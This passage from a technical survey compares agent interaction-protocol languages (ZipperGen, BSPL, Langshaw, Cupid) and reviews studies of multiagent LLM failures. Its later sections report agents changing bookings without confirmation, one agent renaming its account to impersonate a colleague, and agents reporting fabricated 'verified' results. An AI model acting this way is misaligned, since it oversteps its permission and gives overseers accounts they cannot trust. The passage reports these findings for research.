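The main theorem is that, once the control messages are removed, the complete runs of the projected programs are exactly the complete runs of the workflow. It follows that the programs can't deadlock, meaning that every partial run can be extended to a complete one. The proof is difficult because agents move from one part of a workflow to the next at different times. The central lemma shows that the agents still in the earlier part can always finish it in a way that fits whatever the others have already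 done. All the results have been checked in the proof assistant Lean. They hold for every well-typed workflow, so designers don't need to check whether projection will work for each one.

The proof treats each local step as an opaque function that returns a value of the declared type, so it holds whatever a language model answers. It therefore covers only coordination, not the correctness of the answers, as a small experiment by Bollig and colleagues illustrates. They asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to write ZipperGen workflows that split an arithmetic expression among three calculators. The whole answer had to be 0 if a division by zero occurred. GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow at the first attempt in all ten cases, and all ten ran to the end, but four gave the wrong answer because the model had set only the result of the division to 0. Two small local models and GPT-4o mini produced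 no valid workflow in eight attempts per case, and the software rejected their drafts before running anything.

The review workflow could also coordinate its agents correctly without doing what its designer wanted. Executor carries out the plan while the person is still reviewing it, and the critique affects only the summary. Bollig and colleagues intended this behavior, but a designer who wanted approval before execution could write the same workflow by mistake and get the same guarantee.

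The theorem covers only finite runs, so it assumes that every loop ends. Bollig and colleagues do not handle model calls that never return, which they leave to future work. The theorem also relies on first-in-first-out (FIFO) channels, one from each participant to every other. For example, Planner sends Reviewer the decision and then the plan. If the plan arrived first, Reviewer's program would find a plan where it expects a decision.

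### The same workflow in BSPL

A BSPL designer could write the messages of the review workflow like this:

```
Planner -> Executor: Execute[out ID key, out plan]
Planner -> Reviewer: Review[in ID key, in plan, out choice]
Planner -> Orchestrator: Skip[in ID key, out choice, out critique]
Reviewer -> Orchestrator: Critique[in ID key, in plan, out critique]
Executor -> Orchestrator: Result[in ID key, in plan, out result]
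Orchestrator -> Planner: Summary[in ID key, in critique, in result, out summary]
```

*Skip* serves the same purpose as ZipperGen's control message, since Orchestrator can't otherwise learn that no critique is coming. Not counting the summary, a run with a review takes four messages in this protocol and six in ZipperGen, and a run without a review takes three in this protocol and four in ZipperGen. The messages may also arrive in any order.

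The designer has to remember to include *Skip*, because the verifier won't flag its absence. Without *Skip*, the protocol is still live, since Planner could always ask for a review, but Orchestrator would wait indefinitely if Planner decided against one. ZipperGen, by contrast, adds its control messages automatically.

The two approaches also give different kinds of guarantees. Under a live BSPL protocol, compliant agents can still deadlock if their payment policies conflict, as an earlier section showed. ZipperGen's participants run generated programs, which don't allow such private policies. A run fails to finish only if a step doesn't return, a loop doesn't end, or something outside the model fails, such as the network. This guarantee requires every participant to run its generated program. A company can arrange that for its own agents, but a shop can't impose it on its customers' agents.

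### The 2020 comparison

Chopra, Christie and Singh compare Scribble, two versions of trace expressions (which they call Trace-C and Trace-F), HAPN and BSPL. All three authors work on BSPL, and Singh designed it. They ask how well each language handles information, how much flexibility it gives agents and what it requires of the network. For each criterion, they write a small protocol in every language and analyse it by that language's own rules.

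| Test | Scribble | Trace-C and Trace-F | HAPN | BSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible Purchase, in which payment and shipment may cross | Rejected | Rejected | Works unless they cross | Works |
| A seller takes part in a pricing protocol and a catalogue protocol at once | No | No | No | Yes |
| Two price inquiries overlap in four possible ways | One of four | One of four | One of four | All four |
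| Buyer sends *Want* and then *WillPay*, and the network swaps them | Needs an ordered network | Need an ordered network | Needs a synchronous network | Works |
| Buyer accepts, then tells a bank to pay Seller | Works if Seller reads the acceptance first | Rejected | Not tested | Works |

The result for Flexible Purchase follows from how these languages describe concurrency. In a global order, either *Payment* comes before *Shipment* or *Shipment* comes before *Payment*, and the protocol has to give that choice to one role. If Buyer has the choice and decides to receive the shipment first, Seller doesn't know this and waits for the payment, so neither message is sent. Researchers call this a nonlocal choice, and the tools reject protocols that contain one.

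As with the warehouse's Packer, ordered channels don't help in the bank example because the acceptance and the transfer come from different senders. Scribble handles this by having Seller's program ignore the bank until it has read the acceptance. Chopra, Christie and Singh count this against Scribble, because Seller may have good reason to act on the money at once.

BSPL fully satisfied all seven criteria, and no other language fully satisfied more than one. The individual results are easier to trust than the overall comparison. The paper reports running the Scribble, Trace-F and BSPL protocols through those languages' own tools, and Raymond Hu, one of Scribble's developers, and two researchers behind trace expressions commented on drafts. But the criteria come from an architecture in which agents must accept any message at any time over an unordered network, the setting Singh designed BSPL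 for. The paper also deliberately gives little weight to tool support and popularity.

Some of the scores depend on close readings. Some research versions of Scribble have an operator for parallel activity, which the paper hypothesizes would fail in the same way as the interleaving operator in trace expressions. Overlapping price inquiries would also mostly work in Scribble if each message had a conversation number. The paper rejects this solution because the programmer must manage the numbers outside the protocol, and because some interactions, such as the earlier insurance claims, need more than one. These are reasons to prefer BSPL's keys, but a programmer handling simple purchases may not mind managing the numbers.

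### Other yardsticks and later results

Researchers who work on other languages have used criteria on which BSPL does less well. Winikoff, Yadav and Padgham, who designed HAPN, tried writing protocols in BSPL and found it "more of a core calculus than a usable notation". They also tested how easily people read and write HAPN, AUML and statecharts, but did not include BSPL in those tests. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi compared tools for remote patient monitoring and noted that trace expressions and HAPN had editing software while BSPL had none. Both evaluations were published in 2018, before Kiko and Orpheus, and both groups compared BSPL with languages of their own.

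Li and Wies (2026), in *Implementability of Global Distributed Protocols modulo Network Architectures*, give conditions that decide whether a global protocol is implementable on a given kind of network. They prove the conditions correct with a proof assistant and build them into a tool called Sprout(A). The tool covers five kinds of network, including one that keeps messages in order between each pair of agents, one that gives each receiver a single queue, and one that keeps no order. Of the 28 test protocols that the tool found implementable with order between pairs, 14 were also implementable with no order, 13 were not, and the tool timed out on one. The 13 include simplified versions of HTTP and the login standard OAuth.

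A stricter queue can leave an agent stuck. Suppose a global order requires the warehouse's Packer to receive each wrapped item before its label. If all of Packer's messages share a single queue and a label arrives first, the label blocks the item behind it. On an unordered network, Packer can receive the item when it arrives, even if the label came first.

By the same reasoning, *Want* and *WillPay* pass Li and Wies's conditions even without ordered delivery, although the 2020 comparison concluded that an order-based protocol can't handle them in that setting. The two groups define "receive" differently. Li and Wies count a message as received when the program takes it, which lets the program take the message it needs and leave the rest waiting, while Chopra, Christie and Singh count it as received as soon as the network delivers it. Designers who don't mind their agents leaving messages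 unread can use order-based protocols on more networks than the comparison suggests.

The objection about concurrency has held up better. Li and Wies require that whenever a protocol branches, a single sender chooses which branch to take, because without this rule no algorithm can decide in general whether a protocol is implementable. The rule excludes Flexible Purchase.

*A Principled Approach to Concurrency, Nondeterminism, and Asynchrony in Choreographies* (Qin, Peressotti and Montesi, 2026) relaxes the rule by letting a *receiver* settle a choice. (A choreography is a global program that software projects into one program per participant.) In the paper's example, two clients request a lock on a shared inventory, and the server grants it to the client whose request it takes first. Proofs checked in Lean show that the projected programs match the choreography and can't deadlock, though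 they still assume ordered channels between pairs of participants. This approach handles races between clients, but it doesn't obviously handle Flexible Purchase. If Seller owned the choice there, Buyer would pay and then wait for the goods in one branch, but wait for the goods and then pay in the other, and projection can't merge the two into one program.

Designers can work around this by splitting each company into two participants, one for goods and one for money, so that payment and shipment involve different programs and can happen at the same time. The two halves must then exchange messages to share any information.

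### When a language model makes the decisions

Session types offer assurance at compile time, but only for code that can be type-checked, which a language model cannot be. ZipperGen addresses this by confining the model to typed steps inside a generated program. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) instead enforces the rules while the model runs. The developer describes a single agent's task as a state machine, and the software offers the model only the tools that are legal in the current state, much as a BSPL adapter offers only enabled messages.

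Sikaroudi tested this on 50 airline customer-service tasks in which simulated customers told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. When only the prompt contained the confirmation rule, the agent built on GPT-4.1 changed bookings without a clear "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks, and the one built on Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 29 of 128 runs. With Concordat, neither agent did this, but that result was guaranteed because the same test for "yes" unlocks the tools and scores the result. The more informative findings are how often the prompt failed and that enforcement did not significantly reduce task success.

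Writing the state machine into the prompt takes less work but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In *FASTRIC*, Jin (2025) did this for a three-state tutoring task at four levels of detail and measured how closely models followed the state machine. DeepSeek-V3.2 followed it perfectly at three levels. ChatGPT-5 scored 0.90 out of 1 at the third level and 0.39 at the fourth, the most detailed.

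### A choice table

A company that runs all its agents on one platform and wants a fixed workflow loses little by specifying the message order, and it can generate programs from the specification. The case for BSPL is strongest when several organisations write their own agents and those agents need to act without waiting for one another. The table lists the main considerations.

| Consideration | Favours an order-based language | Favours BSPL |
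|---|---|---|
| Network | It keeps messages in order between each pair of agents, or a tool such as Sprout(A) has passed the protocol for a weaker network | Messages may overtake one another, and agents should be able to act on each as it arrives |
| Freedom for agents | One designer fixes the workflow, and agents decide only at marked points | Principals decide when to act, and their messages may cross |
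| Assurance before running | The generated programs can't deadlock, if every participant runs them | The protocol is safe and live, but compliant agents may still wait for each other |
| Assurance at run time | Monitors can check each agent against its projected part | The adapter blocks illegal messages and refuses contradictory ones |
| Number of parties | With two, each usually sees the other's decisions; with more, some need extra messages to learn which branch the others took | Messages from several senders meet at one agent; the designer must ensure that each role gets the information it needs |
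| Tools | Session-type tools exist for Python, Java, C, Go, Scala, Rust, OCaml and F#; ZipperGen is in Python | Kiko for Python, which its developers rated as stable in 2025, and Orpheus for Jason, then a beta version; both come from the group around BSPL |

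## Specifying actions and commitments instead of messages

BSPL describes an interaction one message at a time. Chopra and colleagues write in their 2025 toolsuite paper that one can think of it as "an assembly language for operational protocols". Assembly language, a notation close to a processor's own instructions, can express any program, but the programmer has to spell out steps that a higher-level language would handle.

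In BSPL, those steps are parameters that exist only to coordinate. *Buy* and *Reject* both create `done`, which stops Buyer from sending both. Unlike the ID, item and price, `done` doesn't describe the deal, since the message name already shows Buyer's answer. BSPL treats both kinds of parameter alike, so the designer has to translate every "this or that, but not both" rule into extra parameters by hand.

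### Langshaw, clause by clause

Singh, Christie and Chopra (2024), in *Langshaw*, propose a higher-level language in which the designer lists actions and software generates the coordination. They named it after John Langshaw Austin, the philosopher whose ideas also lay behind KQML. This is their Purchase protocol, with a comment added to each action:

```
Purchase
who Buyer, Seller, Shipper
what ID key, Reject or Deliver
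do
  Buyer: RFQ(ID, item)                              // ask what something costs
  Seller: Quote(ID, item, price)                    // make an offer
  Buyer: Accept(ID, item, price, address)           // order the goods
  Buyer: Reject(ID, Quote)                          // turn the offer down
  Seller: Instruct(ID, Accept, item, address, fee)  // hire the shipper
  Shipper: Deliver(ID, Instruct, item, address)     // hand over the parcel
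sayso
  Buyer > Seller: item
  Seller > Buyer: price
  Buyer: address
  Seller: fee
nono
  Accept Reject
  Reject Deliver
nogo
  Reject -/> Instruct
```

The rules refer to a social state, an imagined shared record of every action performed so far.

- `who` lists the roles.
- `what` names the key and defines completion. A purchase is complete once Buyer has rejected or Shipper has delivered.
- `do` lists the actions, each with its performer and its attributes (Langshaw's word for parameters). An action has no receiver. Its name is also an attribute, which gets a value when the action happens, so Buyer can perform `Reject(ID, Quote)` only after a quote.
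- `sayso` specifies who may set an attribute that has no value yet. Where two roles may set it, the one before the `>` has priority.
- `nono` lists pairs of actions that must not both happen in one enactment.
- `nogo` works in one direction. After *Reject*, Seller may not perform *Instruct*, but *Instruct* may happen before *Reject* or at the same moment. Purchase doesn't need this rule, because *Instruct* depends on *Accept*, which already excludes *Reject*. Singh and colleagues included it as an illustration.

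There are no `in`, `out` or `nil` marks. If an attribute already has a value, an agent must reuse it. Otherwise, the agent may set it if it has sayso. Seller has sayso over both the item and the price, so it can make an unsolicited offer. Buyer also has sayso over both, so it can order at a price it chooses without waiting for a quote. A BSPL designer would have to write a separate version of the message for each case.

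A BSPL protocol is unsafe if two roles can set the same value. In Langshaw the ranking settles such conflicts, and a protocol is unsafe only if two roles can perform actions that a `nono` lists as incompatible. Suppose the designer deletes the line `Accept Reject`. Buyer could then accept, Seller could instruct Shipper, and Buyer could reject at the same moment as Shipper delivers. The rejection and the delivery would each be legal given the social state at that moment, and both would succeed, although the protocol lists them as incompatible. The infrastructure could only choose arbitrarily which one to cancel, so the designer has to catch the fault beforehand with a verifier.

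The verifier also checks liveness, which fails if agents have too little sayso. For example, without the line for `price`, no agent could quote. Singh and colleagues timed the liveness check on 13 small protocols. Purchase took about 0.5 seconds, its unsafe variant 0.9 seconds, and the others less than 0.1 seconds each.

### When both sides set the price

*Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026) describes a programming model for Langshaw agents and explains it with a price conflict. Buyer asks for an item and, without waiting for an answer, attempts *Accept* at a price of 100, while Seller attempts *Quote* at 90. Both actions set the price for the same ID.

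1. Both attempts become pending, which means that they are not yet part of the social state.
2. The adapter compares them. Both set `price`, and Seller has priority over it.
3. *Quote* succeeds, and the price is 90.
4. *Accept* fails as a whole, so the address that Buyer supplied doesn't count either.
5. Buyer learns of the failure and attempts *Accept* again, now at 90.

Buyer's code makes a new decision when it retries. If Seller had quoted 120, Buyer's first attempt would have failed in the same way, and Buyer could have rejected the quote instead of retrying. Seller's priority therefore never commits Buyer to a price that Buyer has not seen.

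Two attempts can also make each other fail. If neither the item nor the price has a value yet, and Buyer attempts *Accept* while Seller attempts *Quote* for the same ID, both attempts fail because Buyer has priority over the item and Seller has priority over the price.

As in Kiko, the programmer chooses among the actions that the adapter offers. But an attempt can now fail after the adapter has accepted it, so the programmer needs code to handle that failure. Until the result is known, the adapter holds back any action that conflicts with the pending one or depends on its values. For example, a Buyer with a pending *Accept* can't attempt *Reject*.

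### The same agent over different infrastructure

Peach has three adapters, and a developer switches between them by changing a configuration. Two keep the social state in a shared store, such as a database. The third sends messages directly between agents, without a store. The agents' code stays the same, but the outcome can differ, as the price conflict shows.

| Adapter | How it settles attempts | *Accept* at 100 against *Quote* at 90 |
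|---|---|---|
| Batched store | It collects attempts for a set time, from milliseconds to days, and then compares them | The price is 90 if both fall in the same batch |
| Instantaneous store | It settles each attempt on arrival | Whichever arrives first sets the price |
| Direct messages | An agent without top priority must ask permission before it sets a value | The price is 90 if Seller quotes before Buyer's request arrives, and otherwise 100 |

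With the instantaneous store, Seller's priority over the price has no effect, because the adapter never has two rival attempts to compare. The choice of adapter is therefore partly a business decision. Chopra and colleagues make a similar point about batches. If agents can see one another's pending actions, a batch can implement a right of first refusal, such as a tenant's right to buy a house before anyone else. In a financial market, the same visibility would let an agent with priority exploit other agents' orders.

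To run a Langshaw protocol over direct messages, software compiles it into BSPL, which the programmer never sees. Suppose Buyer wants to order at its own price. Its adapter sends *Request* to Seller and keeps *Accept* pending. If Seller has not set a price, its adapter replies with *Approve*, and Buyer's adapter then sends *Accept*. If Seller has already quoted a price, Buyer learns from the quote that its request has failed.

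Getting permission here takes two messages, which make one round trip. With more roles in the ranking, each passes the request up to the next, and the top role answers directly, so a role in third place needs three extra messages. A role with top priority needs none, so a purchase in which Buyer names the item and Seller names the price avoids the extra messages. Under the compiler's rules, Seller can no longer set the price after approving, so if Buyer's agent then fails permanently, the purchase never gets a price.

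Another drawback is that the compiler can produce unnecessary copies of messages. A BSPL message has one receiver, so the compiler creates a separate message for every role that needs any of an action's attributes. Taken literally, this rule sends every action in Purchase to both other roles, because each action contains the item or appears in the completion rule. A purchase that ends in delivery has five actions and would need ten messages, while a designer working by hand could use five. The copies also reveal more than necessary, since Shipper would see the price in *Quote* and Buyer would see the fee in *Instruct*.

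Singh and colleagues argue that every message-based enactment of a compiled protocol corresponds to one that Langshaw allows. The Peach paper includes no such theorem for its compiler. In Singh and colleagues' compiler, the role with priority hands over its authority without being asked, whereas Peach's compiler uses requests. Neither paper measures the extra traffic. All three Peach adapters were prototypes when the paper appeared, and Christie and colleagues used only the shared store when they modelled Google's shopping protocol.

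### What a message commits an agent to

Langshaw specifies who may set the price of figs, but not what Seller owes a Buyer who pays it. The same researchers use commitments to specify this. A commitment is one agent's promise to another that if one event happens, a second event will too. Agents create and fulfil commitments by sending messages. A commitment depends only on events that agents can record, so it can be checked without inspecting an agent's internal state, unlike the beliefs and intentions in the FIPA standard.

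Chopra, Christie and Singh (2023), in *Interaction-Oriented Programming*, put commitments on top of a BSPL purchase protocol:

```
Seller -> Buyer: Quote[out ID key, out item, out price]
Buyer -> Seller: Accept[in ID key, in item, in price, out addr]
Buyer -> Seller: Pay[in ID key, in item, in price, out amt]
Seller -> Buyer: Deliver[in ID key, in addr, out status]
Seller -> Buyer: Refund[in ID key, in amt, out rAmt, out status]
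```

Buyer may pay before or after delivery, and Seller may deliver or refund but not both. Seller's main promise is a separate text in a language called Cupid:

```
commitment PurchaseCom Seller to Buyer
  create Quote
  detach (Accept and Pay) within Quote + 5d where amt >= price
  discharge Deliver within detached PurchaseCom + 10d
```

Suppose Seller quotes €10 for figs on 1 March, and Buyer accepts on 2 March and pays on 3 March. The table gives the five states a commitment can reach.

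| State | Meaning for this purchase | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Created | Seller has made the promise by quoting | 1 March |
| Detached | Buyer has done its part, so Seller now owes the figs unconditionally | 3 March |
| Discharged | Seller has delivered in time | Before 13 March |
| Violated | Seller owes the figs and has missed the deadline | 13 March |
| Expired | Buyer did not accept and pay in time, so Seller owes nothing | 6 March, if Buyer had not paid |

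BSPL can't express the condition `amt >= price` or the deadlines. The protocol lets Buyer pay €1 for figs that cost €10, but that payment doesn't detach the commitment.

### How Cupid and Azorus compute the states

Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, define each state as a query over a database in which every kind of message has its own table and every row has a time. For violations of the commitment above, the query works roughly like this:

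1. Match the rows for *Quote*, *Accept* and *Pay* that have the same ID.
2. Keep those in which acceptance and payment came within five days of the quote and the amount is at least the price.
3. Take the later of the acceptance and the payment as the moment the commitment became detached.
4. Remove every purchase with a delivery less than ten days after that moment.
5. Of the rest, keep those whose deadline has passed.

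Chopra and Singh show that, without matching by ID, a promise written as "if someone pays the price, I will deliver the item", for all prices and all items, would oblige the merchant to deliver every item as soon as anyone paid anything. The Cupid compiler generates the queries in SQL, the standard database language, and they are hundreds of lines long.

*Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) brings the same states to agents written in Jason. A programmer can write plans that check a commitment's state before sending a message, or plans that start when the state changes. For example, a plan can ship the figs once the promise to deliver them is detached. Azorus includes Orpheus's adapter rules, so the agent can still send only legal messages.

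Chopra and colleagues argue that an agent needs both the protocol and commitment layers. An agent programmed from the protocol alone might ship the goods whenever a payment arrives, even after the offer has expired. If it were programmed only from the commitments, it might refund an overdue order and then ship it as well, which the protocol forbids.

Cupid and Azorus give different results when Seller delivers before Buyer pays. Under Cupid's definition, the promise above is discharged only once Buyer pays, because the delivery deadline depends on the payment. Under Azorus, it is discharged as soon as Seller delivers.

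Azorus's adapter updates a purchase's commitments only when the agent sends or receives a message about that purchase, a limitation the paper doesn't discuss. A missed deadline produces no message, so a plan that should send a refund after a violation may never start. The programmer can avoid this by running the query on a schedule.

### Legal messages, broken promise

In the purchase above, suppose Seller receives the payment on 3 March but does not deliver until 20 March. Seller's adapter allows the delivery because *Deliver* needs only the ID and the address, which Seller has known since 2 March. The enactment ends complete, with one value for every parameter, even though Seller has been in violation since 13 March.

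Chopra and colleagues pair the promise with a second one. If Seller violates the first, it has two days to refund at least what Buyer paid.

```
commitment Compensation Seller to Buyer
  create Quote
  detach violated PurchaseCom
  discharge Refund within violated PurchaseCom + 2d where rAmt >= amt
```

Seller could have kept this promise by issuing a refund before 15 March, so by 20 March it has broken both promises. The late delivery then rules out any refund within the protocol, because *Deliver* and *Refund* both create `status`.

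Agents can also fail to trade without violating any commitment. In an earlier section, a buyer that wanted the goods first and a seller that wanted the money first waited for each other forever. If each has committed to act once the other does, neither commitment becomes detached, and both expire.

The two agents may disagree about whether a promise still holds. *Tosca* (2017) calls agreement on this point alignment, and requires it in addition to safety and liveness. Azorus records when an agent sends or receives each message. Suppose Seller quotes at noon on 1 March, and Buyer accepts the next day but pays at 11:59 a.m. on 6 March. If the payment takes five minutes to arrive, Buyer's records show that Seller owes the figs, while Seller's records show that the offer has expired. A designer could have Buyer include the time in *Pay* so that both agents use the same time, but Buyer could then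 backdate a late payment.

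## Evidence that protocol-first design reduces errors

Proofs give the most certain evidence, but only about particular errors. Kiko's first theorem implies that no purchase can end up with two prices if the protocol is safe and every agent uses a correct adapter. A proof can't show how often hand-coded agents would have made that mistake. If it happens once in a million purchases, few shops would learn a new language to prevent it.

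Comparisons of code show how much work the tools do for programmers. Baldoni and colleagues, who describe their evaluation of Orpheus as conceptual, extend the NetBill change from the earlier section by also letting the customer pay at any time after the quote. The Orpheus programmer only has to delete one more field. But the researchers chose the example and wrote both versions of the code, and nobody counted the mistakes that other programmers make in either style.

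### Strabo and Google's checkout

A case study can test whether a method works on a system that the method's inventors didn't design. In UCP, Google's shopping standard from the first section, a shopper's agent called Platform buys from a merchant's agent called Business. Platform has five checkout operations: *Create*, *Get*, *Update*, *Complete* (which places the order) and *Cancel*. Business answers with the current state of the checkout.

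Christie and colleagues modelled these operations in Langshaw, the action-based language from the previous section, and found several rules that UCP leaves implicit.

| What UCP leaves implicit or open | How the Langshaw model treats it |
|---|---|
| Platform must wait for each reply before its next operation on a checkout | An action that needs an earlier action names it |
| Which side may set which value | The `sayso` clause lists the values each role may set |
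| What identifies a *Create*, since Business makes up the checkout's identifier only in its reply | Platform chooses a key and includes it in *Create* |
| Which version of a checkout counts after an *Update* has overwritten part of it | Values never change, so a revised order is a new checkout |

The waiting rule matters most, because it prevents the race between *Update* and *Complete* described in the first section. The first model, SimpleUCP, has no *Update*. To change an order, Platform cancels the checkout and creates a new one, which it can complete only after Business confirms it. But no rule in SimpleUCP stops Platform from completing a checkout that it has cancelled. Christie and colleagues note that cancellation and completion can coincide, and that Business may then have to choose between them. Under these rules, the adapter would also keep offering *Complete* for every abandoned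 version of an order. An agent that completes whatever it can might buy both the old and new versions, unless Business refuses.

A second model numbers each change and forbids completion after a cancellation. Its *Complete* depends on the original *Create*, not on the reply to the latest change, so the developer still has to make sure that Platform completes the newest version.

The study also found a weakness in Google's sample client. UCP requires a key with each request so that the merchant can ignore repeats, but the client generates a new random key for every request. The key stays the same if the network resends a request. If the program tries again, it sends a new key, and the merchant may create a second order. Christie and colleagues moved the key into their own proxy, a program that translates Langshaw actions into web requests, but they don't say that a retry there would reuse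 the old key.

The Platform agent then completed checkouts with Google's reference server, connecting through the proxy. The agent took 97 lines of code, against 915 for Google's sample client. The proxy took another 163, for a total of 260, or 28% of the length of Google's client.

This is weak evidence about errors. A shorter program may have fewer defects, but nobody counted defects in either one. Christie and colleagues wrote the short program themselves, while Google's client is sample code that Google had no reason to make short. Successful checkouts can't show which client is more reliable either, because the race appears only when the network delays a message at the wrong moment. Christie and colleagues write that their test "is not an exhaustive evaluation of protocol conformance".

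The list of unstated rules is more useful. To write the model, the researchers had to ask who sets each value and what must come first, and the answers were missing from a standard that companies intend to use. A careful reader might have found the same gaps without Langshaw.

### How A2A and similar standards describe interaction

Like UCP, the Agent2Agent (A2A) standard has an informal specification. A2A, which Google developed and the Linux Foundation now manages, lets one agent hand a task to another. An agent publishes an Agent Card that lists what it can do and how to contact it. A task moves through states such as "submitted", "working", "completed" and "canceled".

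Christie and colleagues note that A2A describes task states in prose and doesn't specify whether an agent may resume a cancelled task. If a client cancels a translation and then sends a corrected text, one company's agent might restart the work and charge for it, while another's might refuse, and both companies could claim to follow the standard. The researchers suggest modelling A2A's tasks in Langshaw but haven't done so.

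Like BSPL, A2A lets agents keep their plans, tools and prompts private. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that this privacy also makes debugging and verification harder. One open problem they list is how to diagnose a coordination failure that the state of the task alone doesn't explain. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a related standard for agents' access to tools and data, specifies how an agent calls a tool, but not whether the call is authorised or safe.

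### Experiments with programmers

There appears to be no controlled study of developers using BSPL, Langshaw or their adapters, and no replication by researchers outside the group. The nearest evidence concerns the Agent Conversation Reasoning Engine (ACRE), a tool from University College Dublin. ACRE compares each incoming message with a protocol expressed as a state machine and reports an error if the message doesn't fit.

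In *Evaluation of a Conversation Management Toolkit for Multi Agent Programming*, Lillis, Collier and Jordan (2014) randomly assigned students to write a trading agent with or without ACRE. The agent had to open a bank account, buy stocks and take part in auctions by exchanging messages with agents that the researchers supplied. Some students were undergraduates at Fudan University in Shanghai, who had three hours, and the others were professional developers on a part-time master's course in Dublin.

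| | Fudan, ACRE | Fudan, no ACRE | Dublin, ACRE | Dublin, no ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs analysed | 23 | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| Protocols completed, on average | 5.43 | 5.85 | 4.4 | 4.67 |
| Lines of code per protocol | 18.35 | 27.06 | 18.93 | 14.87 |
| Never checked who had sent a message | ACRE checks | 8 | ACRE checks | 5 |
| Never checked whether a message came at the right stage | ACRE checks | 11 | ACRE checks | 7 |

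ACRE didn't make programmers measurably faster or slower. Code written with it was shorter at Fudan and longer in Dublin, though the Dublin difference was not statistically significant.

Of the 29 programmers without ACRE, only three always checked that a message came at the right stage, and all three sometimes failed to check the sender. A dishonest agent could have convinced most of the programs written without ACRE that they had bought shares they never ordered. This supports the claim that programmers forget such checks even when they have a diagram of the protocol, as these programmers did.

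But the faults were only potential, because every agent in the game behaved correctly. ACRE's developers also judged the code themselves, and they looked for weaknesses that ACRE rules out by design. They don't report what other mistakes the ACRE users made.

The result doesn't transfer directly to information protocols either. ACRE requires messages to arrive in a fixed sequence, so it would report an error if a payment arrived before its request. BSPL's adapters accept such a payment, but, as an earlier section showed, Kiko's published check also accepts a forged *Buy* for a purchase that nobody requested, which ACRE would detect.

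### How agents built on language models fail

Many new multiagent systems consist of language models that write to one another. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular frameworks and produced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. They found that communication protocols are often not enough to fix misalignment between agents.

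Sorting MAST's 14 kinds by what an adapter can enforce gives a rough estimate of what a protocol could prevent.

| Effect of a protocol | Kinds of failure in MAST | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter can block it | An agent acts outside its role | Under 2% |
| It helps if the designer plans for it, and only in part | Repeating steps, losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation, withholding information, not knowing when to stop, stopping too early, skipping checks | Just under half |
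| It doesn't help | Departing from the task, drifting off the subject, not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning, checking wrongly | About half |

The middle row depends heavily on design. For example, a designer can give the final answer the parameter `in review`, so that no agent can send an answer before a review exists, but the reviewing agent can still write "looks fine" without reading anything.

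A later study, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), gives a narrower estimate. It analysed 95 failed runs individually to identify where each error began and which kinds of control could have addressed it. A coordination protocol could have addressed 18 of them (19%), and was the most direct remedy for only four. An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have addressed 70. A language model annotated the runs without a human check of the sample, and the researchers didn't rerun any system with the controls in place.

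Several of their cases show where the limits lie:

- **A changed task.** In ten runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. If the manager's message had `in task`, its adapter would copy the original text unchanged. A manager that is supposed to rewrite the task needs a new parameter for its own version, and the protection disappears.
- **The wrong recipient.** An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. An adapter takes each role's address from its configuration, so the question would have reached the right person. A protocol wouldn't have stopped the agent from renaming the account, which is not a message.
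- **An answer that no agent gave.** In 25 runs of one benchmark, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent and the surrounding software then printed a final answer of its own. If the answer had to be a message from that agent, the run would simply have stayed incomplete.
- **A false value.** A checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified. No rule about who may send what, and when, rules out that report.

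The last case is the most common of these problems. Fabrications, in which an agent asserted something it had never observed, started 25 of the 95 failures. Another 40 began with a wrong decision based on adequate information. A protocol can make some fabrications harder. If a map service is a role and only that role can create `distance`, the checking agent's adapter has to copy the service's figure. The agent can still misreport the figure in a free-text summary, and the map service can still be wrong.

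Debates between models show the same limit. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed debates and found that agents had failed to recover from or correct an error in 94.9% of them. An agent that abandons a correct answer because the others disagree still sends a message the protocol allows. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures. Access to a search tool cut the failure rate on two question-answering tests from 74.6% to 36.4%.

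Pitre and colleagues also looked at 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Counting errors only in failed runs is therefore weak evidence of what caused the failures.

A protocol's benefit is easiest to see in message-format errors. *MASLab* (2025) analysed the multiagent method AgentVerse running on a small open model, a case chosen because it was an outlier. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 53% of its failures on a general-knowledge test and 57% on a mathematics test. A message schema would detect such errors, and an adapter that asks the model only for the missing values leaves it less to format, but neither makes a weak model produce a usable value.

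*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme that sorts failed handoffs between agents into four kinds, including a "data gap" and "referential drift". Required parameters close a data gap but don't help with referential drift, where two agents use one name for different things, such as the two Springfields in the first section.

### A protocol layer that researchers measured

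Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs*, measured failures with and without a protocol. Their system, SEMAP, extends A2A with contracts that state what each agent needs and must produce, messages with typed contents, and a sequence of stages with a check before each transition. SEMAP is closer to an order-based protocol than to BSPL. They compared it with a system built on MetaGPT, an existing framework, and had a language model count the failures in each of MAST's three groups.

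In four comparisons on programming tasks, total failures fell from 538 to 245. Individual reductions, including those on finding security flaws, ranged from 8% to 70%. Failures from misalignment between agents fell from 54 to 17 in the programming tasks, only about an eighth of the total improvement. Most of the gain came from clearer specifications and better checking.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of structured messages from the effect of the contracts and checks, and Mao and colleagues leave that to future work. It also counts failures instead of solved tasks. Still, it is direct evidence from outside the BSPL group that adding explicit structure can reduce failures in systems of this kind.

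### Do protocols restrict flexible models?

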